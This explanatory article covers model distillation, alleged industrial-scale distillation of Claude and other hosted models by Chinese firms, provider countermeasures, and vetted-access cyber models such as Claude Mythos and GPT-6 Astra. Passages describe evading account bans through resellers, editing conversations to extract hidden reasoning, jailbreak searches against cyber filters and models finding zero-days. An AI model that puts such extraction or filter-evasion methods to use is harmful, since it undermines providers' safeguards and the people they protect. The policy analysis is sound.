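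Cursor had two further defences that most builders lack. It could fall back on its own model and on Grok, and its size made it an expensive customer to drop. Cursor also expected SpaceX's computing power to yield stronger models that cost less to run, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. The sale therefore made Cursor less dependent on outside models, even as it put its access to them at risk.

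A smaller builder can get some of the same protection by contract. It can ask for a minimum notice period, access to new models during that period, and a change-of-control clause that names the buyers it covers and applies only once a sale is complete. Terms like these would have prevented Windsurf's six-week shortage. But a provider has little reason to grant them to a small customer unless the customer can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

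## Training rival models on a hosted model's outputs

The dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX was largely about what a customer may do with the answers it buys. The concern was distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Providers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In 2026, American providers and government agencies accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had also distilled American models to some extent.

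### From prompts to a student model

Suppose the contract-checking firm wants its own small model so that it can stop paying a provider for every lease. It collects several thousand leases, asks the hosted model which clauses in each are unusual, and stores the replies. A lawyer checks the replies and throws out the bad ones. The firm then downloads an open-weight model and trains it on the remaining replies.

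During training, the student reads a lease and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. It does this by reducing the average loss:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the teacher's reply, and each p is the probability the student gave to one of them. A token the student gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 90% adds 0.11.

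A provider that distils its own model has an advantage because it can see the probability the model gave to each alternative word. Outsiders usually see only the words the model chose, so they need more examples to teach a student model the same thing. Replies that include the model's reasoning are also more useful for training than replies that give only a conclusion, such as "clause 14 is unusual".

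The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A score takes only a few tokens to write, so at $5 per million input tokens, grading an answer with 2,000 tokens of input costs about one cent. The method works even if the provider hides the teacher's reasoning.

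### What the student learns

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly picked up its style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

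In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The Qwen model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

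The same month, DeepSeek ran a larger experiment, training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced by its own reasoning model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on the same competition, while a model of that size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error, without a teacher's examples, scored 47%. So distillation can work better than trial and error, at least for a small model.

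In both experiments the student was already a capable model trained on trillions of words. A thousand examples can teach such a model to work through a problem in steps, but they can't supply the knowledge it uses in those steps.

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its own distillation experiments had produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it accused Chinese companies of running. It also found that distillation could help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gave no scores for these experiments and has an interest in the conclusion, but the 2025 results make the general claim plausible.

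A student model trained on a hosted model's outputs doesn't inherit all of the provider's safeguards. It may learn to refuse some requests if refusals appear in its training data, but the separate filters that screen the hosted model's traffic stay on the provider's servers. The outputs also reveal very little about how the hosted model works inside, so a company can't learn from Claude's replies how to build a model that needs less memory or runs on fewer chips.

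### The clause against competing models

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, according to Particle.news' *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony*. Providers tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, but using it to replicate a leading model without permission breaks their terms, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The contract-checking firm's small model would probably be safe, though a firm that sold such a model to other developers would have more reason to worry. DeepSeek, by contrast, let anyone train on R1's outputs.

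The clause was at issue in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 30 April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk said "Partly," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Asked whether OpenAI's technology had played any part in developing xAI, Musk replied that companies commonly use other AIs to validate their own.

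Musk's testimony leaves a lot open. Checking a model against a competitor's outputs is different from training on them, and nobody asked in that exchange how many outputs xAI had used or for which version of Grok. But the admission is better evidence than most in this area, because the head of the company made it under oath and against his own interest. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called it perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then.

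A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer saves its conversations with Claude and sells them, the buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. It is unsettled whether distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, breaks any law when it doesn't breach a contract. Copyright may give providers little protection, since US law covers only works with a human author.

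### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. By its count, they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

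Anthropic said that DeepSeek had collected step-by-step reasoning and used Claude as a grader. DeepSeek had also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

Anthropic identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

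The later allegations were much larger. Anthropic told two senators in a letter dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, Reuters reported. In September, Anthropic published figures for more companies, including Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and the phone maker Xiaomi. The last column of the table shows each count priced at six cents an exchange, on assumptions explained below.

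| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period | Cost at 6 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before 23 February | $9,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Before 23 February | $204,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before 23 February | $780,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days, March–April | $24,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June | $1.7 million |
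| Alibaba, September report | Over 151 million | May–July | $9.1 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July | $1.4 million |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July | $204,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days, July | $726,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap. The average works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first and 1.6 million in the second, so either the campaign grew after the letter or Anthropic found traffic it had missed.

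The counts include more than training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems on which it develops its models, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending private data to an American company.

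Only Anthropic has the records, so nobody else can check its totals. It is also hard to tell who sent a request when a reseller mixes several customers' traffic. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. It also says that accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Lawfare describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Still, ordinary use can't easily explain the scale Anthropic reports, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Alibaba at the peak.

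On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also said that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The advisory only partly confirms the earlier accusations, since some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the providers themselves.

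### What the accused companies and their defenders say

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

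Tian is right that the technique is common, and American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and a service it doesn't sell in China. Neither Tian nor the embassy offered evidence that the accounts belonged to someone else.

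*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because AI companies have trained their models on copyrighted work without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit (Fortune, 2026). Music publishers are suing it for more than $3 billion over song lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics*. The criticism weakens the claim that lawmakers should protect a model's answers more strongly than the books the model learned from, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's allegations are false.

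### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic has not published the number of tokens in the February campaigns. A rough estimate can assume that each exchange had 2,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, and that the companies paid $5 per million tokens for input and $25 for output:

16,000,000 × (2,000 × $5 + 2,000 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 = $960,000

That comes to six cents an exchange. Output makes up $800,000 of the total, so the cost depends mostly on the length of the replies. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is possible with long reasoning, the bill would be about $4.2 million.

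The cost could also be much lower. At the $8,000 of monthly use that SemiAnalysis measured on Anthropic's $200 plan, 120 subscriptions, costing $24,000 in total, would have covered the $960,000. The agencies say Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk. Resellers' fees and banned accounts would add to the cost. Anthropic says some resellers use stolen payment details and API keys, which would shift the cost to other people.

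OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide, so $960,000 is less than 1% of that budget. It is about a sixth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training its V3 model. The purchased answers can improve an existing model, but a company that buys them still has to build or download that model. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text before its final training stages. On these assumptions, the February exchanges would come to 64 billion tokens, less than half a percent of that amount.

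DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, although many people quoted it as the whole cost of the model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the security agencies dispute the figure because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. If that cost means the purchase price of the data, including it changes little, since even ten million exchanges would add only $600,000. The objection is stronger if it refers to the money that OpenAI and others had spent developing the abilities DeepSeek learned from.

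### Whether distillation explains the short lag

Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones much faster than they did in the GPT-3 era. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average up to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

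The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and Anthropic says the companies' progress depends on it "in significant part". In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

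Sceptics, including Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train open models, doubt that distillation accounts for so much. The February figures for DeepSeek support their doubts. Its 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $9,000 at six cents each, and would have contained 300 million tokens of Claude's writing at 2,000 tokens a reply. That seems unlikely to have made the difference for a company that trains on trillions of tokens.

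The volume of outputs is a poor measure of their effect, though. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's mathematics score by training it on 1,000 examples. If so few can matter, DeepSeek's 150,000 may have been useful, but even if Anthropic blocked 99% of such traffic, the rest might still be enough to help a rival.

Timing doesn't settle whether a company trained its model on a rival's outputs either. The company can't collect those outputs before the rival model is released, and a lag of three or four months leaves time to collect them and train on them. MiniMax's quick change of target shows how early the collection can start. But a company that worked out the same methods independently, from published research and hints about what works, could also arrive a few months late.

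American companies also catch up with each other quickly, as Grok 4.6 did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is imperfect because xAI has admitted to some distillation and SpaceX has enormous computing power. Distillation may matter more for a company with fewer chips, because examples from a teacher model replace some of the expensive trial and error.

Distillation can't explain DeepSeek's low prices, which came largely from its own more efficient designs.

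A more telling test is whether followers catch up with models they can't query. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it restricts to vetted customers. Yet according to the House report, an American developer found that month that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The two committees concluded that American policy can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

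This may show that withholding a model gains little time and that the follower didn't need it as a teacher, or Zhipu may have used a different teacher. Anthropic says that before the release Zhipu had distilled the cyber skills of another American company's leading model. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how Zhipu's model would have performed without any such distillation.

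On this evidence, distillation probably shortens the last stage of catching up, in which a company turns a good general model into one that reasons and codes well. It could plausibly save a few months and tens of millions of dollars in experiments. The published evidence does not show that Chinese progress consists mainly of copied answers, since the same companies also needed chips, skilled researchers and models strong enough to learn from those answers.

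### Washington's response

In February, before the government acted, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee that April. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The government promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten China's laboratories.

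Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, which could include adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The bill had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it. In October a bipartisan group introduced a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

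Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues that chip controls help anyway, because a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. This is true of very large campaigns, but an experiment like the one on 1,000 examples needs hardly any chips. Sanctions have also had limited success so far. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released the model the House committees were worried about.

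### Defences and what they cost honest customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation attempts, which raises questions of competition law. Most defences, however, are changes each provider makes to its own service.

The simplest defense is to hide the hosted model's reasoning. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't change the earlier part of a conversation and then continue from Claude's stored reasoning. Anthropic added this rule because attackers edit conversations to make the model reveal its reasoning.

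These restrictions make hosted models less convenient for developers. A builder investigating an agent's mistake can see only a summary of the reasoning, despite paying for all the reasoning tokens. New customers also lose a legitimate way to correct or shorten a long conversation. The restrictions don't fully protect the reasoning, either. Anthropic says one company ran over 12,000 trial requests to find ways of extracting it. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Final answers and grades also remain useful for training even when the provider hides the reasoning.

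Detection is harder on customers because providers can close their accounts by mistake. Providers look for repetitive requests on a narrow subject, accounts that act together and unusual patterns of use. The agencies' warning signs include activity around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. But a programmer who buys a subscription and leaves a coding agent running overnight would show both signs.

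Even an accurate detector can catch many innocent people if fraudulent accounts are rare:

Share of flagged accounts that are honest = honest accounts flagged ÷ all accounts flagged

Suppose a provider has 2 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones (only the 24,000 is a real figure). It then flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones, so almost half of the flagged accounts are honest. If it flags only 0.1% of honest accounts, they make up about 8% of those flagged. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, but it doesn't publish its error rate.

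Identity checks can prevent some mistaken bans. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent users exploited most. Students, researchers and small companies therefore bear much of the burden, and an honest student without the right papers loses access. According to Lawfare, grey-market agents forge documents and even recruit people in low-income countries to complete checks in person, so a determined company can pay to pass.

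The agencies also recommend altering the answers. A provider that suspects distillation can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its style or route the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. Once it has confirmed the abuse, it can change the responses as well. Secrecy helps because an operator who sees an error message knows that the account has failed and can move to another. A company that trains on degraded answers may not discover the problem until it tests the resulting model.

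Secretly giving a customer worse answers does more harm than a ban if the provider suspects that customer by mistake. A builder that receives an error can complain or switch providers, but one that receives slightly worse answers may pass them on to its own customers, blame its software or conclude that the model is poor, while paying full price. The contract-checking firm's lawyers could miss an unusual clause because a fraud detector had wrongly flagged the firm's traffic. Anthropic says it doesn't want its countermeasures to affect legitimate customers' experience, which will be difficult if it can't tell them apart from attackers. Secretly altering answers is defensible, if at all, only after the provider has confirmed who is behind the account.

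Strong safeguards on one model can also push attackers towards another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the other American company's model because they judged those models' protections weaker. A provider therefore has to protect every capable model it still sells, and relies on its competitors to do the same.

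## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: strongest capabilities for vetted customers only

Anthropic also sells a version of Claude Fable with looser filters on cyber requests, called Claude Mythos, but only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI treats its strongest models similarly. The industry uses the term "trusted access" for giving vetted customers capabilities that the provider withholds from the public.

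Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic was concerned about what the model could do with software flaws. An attacker who knows of a flaw can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. The hardest flaws to defend against are zero-days, which the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

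Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly all without human guidance. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

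Anthropic published details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its text. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check that it matches the hash and so existed in April. Until then, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's word for most of the total.

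### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos first to organisations that could fix the flaws, through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

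Anthropic promised about 50 organisations up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly, that is up to about $2 million each, enough to buy 40 billion input tokens and 8 billion output tokens at Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Some partners compete with Anthropic. Google trains the Gemini models, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf over its reported sale to OpenAI, but it gave Google access to its strongest model, presumably because a flaw in Google's browser endangers far more people than a flaw in a code editor. Other partners compete with companies that Anthropic left out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and rivals without access had to compete with them using weaker models.

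On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

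Open-source maintainers could apply for access through an existing programme, but everyone else had no formal process. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

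Anthropic could do this because it had made Fable 5's safeguards strong without making them precise. Filters covered offensive cyber work in a broad sense, along with most biology and chemistry, and passed those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which came out the same day, was the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing's members could use it. (A US export-control order soon suspended both models, as the next section describes.)

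Before June, outsiders had no authorised way to send a request to a model of this class. Afterwards anyone with an account could send requests to the same weights, so the scheme's security depended on filters to stop them from using the model's full hacking skills. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the filters, and didn't find one, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker first.

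The filters also reduce performance for ordinary customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the public version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two are the same model, so the gap presumably comes from tasks that the filters sent to a weaker one.

Anthropic loosened its cyber filters when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The public model could now search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the filters. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to an Opus model.

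Life scientists need vetting for a similar reason. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable therefore sends requests about life-science research to an Opus model, and a drug researcher who wants the stronger Mythos model has to apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

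### What Mythos costs

The table gives each Mythos model's list price and its cost for the earlier task of 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens.

| Model | Released | Input per million | Output per million | The task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 | $1.00 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.40 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.40 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $0.32 |

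The price fell by 60% in two months and by 68% in seven months. Anthropic didn't explain the June cut in detail. The newer model may be cheaper to run, and selling the same weights to the public as Fable spreads the cost of developing them over many more tokens.

Since June, vetted customers have paid the same standard rate for Mythos as everyone else pays for Fable, although many would probably pay more for its looser filters. Anthropic controls access to Mythos through applications rather than price. OpenAI does the same for its cyber programme and says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. A high price would be a poor safeguard, since a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could afford it. But a company that fails the vetting can't get access by paying more.

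### Applying to Anthropic

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants generally by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only weaker models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, and Project Glasswing's members moved into the highest.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
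| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work. For the second tier, a testing firm needs evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm without such evidence can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

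Approval to use Mythos covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's tiers

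OpenAI had a tiered system before Anthropic did. By June 2026 it offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks (OpenAI). Later that month it initially limited its next model family, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the US government asked for this limit and that OpenAI told the government who the partners were.

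In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to find zero-days and link exploits together. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's own test, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Members had to accept monitoring and sign legal statements, and from September individual accounts needed a hardware security key (The Next Web).

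OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models at that level. A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In a separate assessment, Astra built a complete attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

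OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI planned to extend the advanced capabilities to Daybreak Blue later.

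That expansion has been narrow. This is how OpenAI's help page divides access after the release of GPT-6.2:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
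| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher can ask Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with looser filters but can't apply for the equivalent on either version of Astra.

The newest models are also stricter by default. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reported. In early tests, the newer model was also less resistant to attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI tightened the limits in response, and acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate vulnerability research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Defenders without Red approval who upgraded in November therefore got less help with that work.

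### What a head start is worth

The case for vetting customers is that it gives defenders time. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. If defenders have fixed the worst flaws by then, attackers will find less to exploit. Companies without an Anthropic account benefit too, because when the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, every company that installs the update is safer.

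The head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws about as fast as they find them. By early June Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching them. Defenders using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, which then ran on the public Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks (CyberScoop). At that rate of about 700 a week, patching 10,000 flaws would take about 14 weeks, and members would find more in the meantime. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different software.

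Once a patch is written, users still have to install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP said they expected attackers using AI to overwhelm many organisations in the near term.

### The firms and countries outside

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, which is at most about one for every thousand in that estimate. Repairs to shared software don't help with code that only one organisation uses. Microsoft's access to Mythos, for example, doesn't help a hospital fix the code of its own booking system.

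Choosing members by how many people an attack on them would affect also favours large companies, since they have the most users. This is a reasonable way to protect the public, but it decided which security vendors could build on the best model. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated zones, advertises itself as the first vendor of its kind to announce that Anthropic had verified it, which suggests that approval has some commercial value.

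Anthropic also sells security software. On 21 August it moved Claude Security to Mythos 5, while its partners' products were to get the model "soon", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic justified the move by saying that a product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested patches is much safer than direct access, because the user can't steer the model towards an attack. The reasoning is sound, but it applies just as well to rivals' scanners, and Anthropic decides which of those may run on Mythos.

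The October programme reduces the advantage for large firms. A two-person company with one recent credit for discovering a flaw can apply for Red Team Access, and an individual should get a decision on Defense Access within two days. But the first members had already had Mythos for six months, and they may keep the customers they won in that time.

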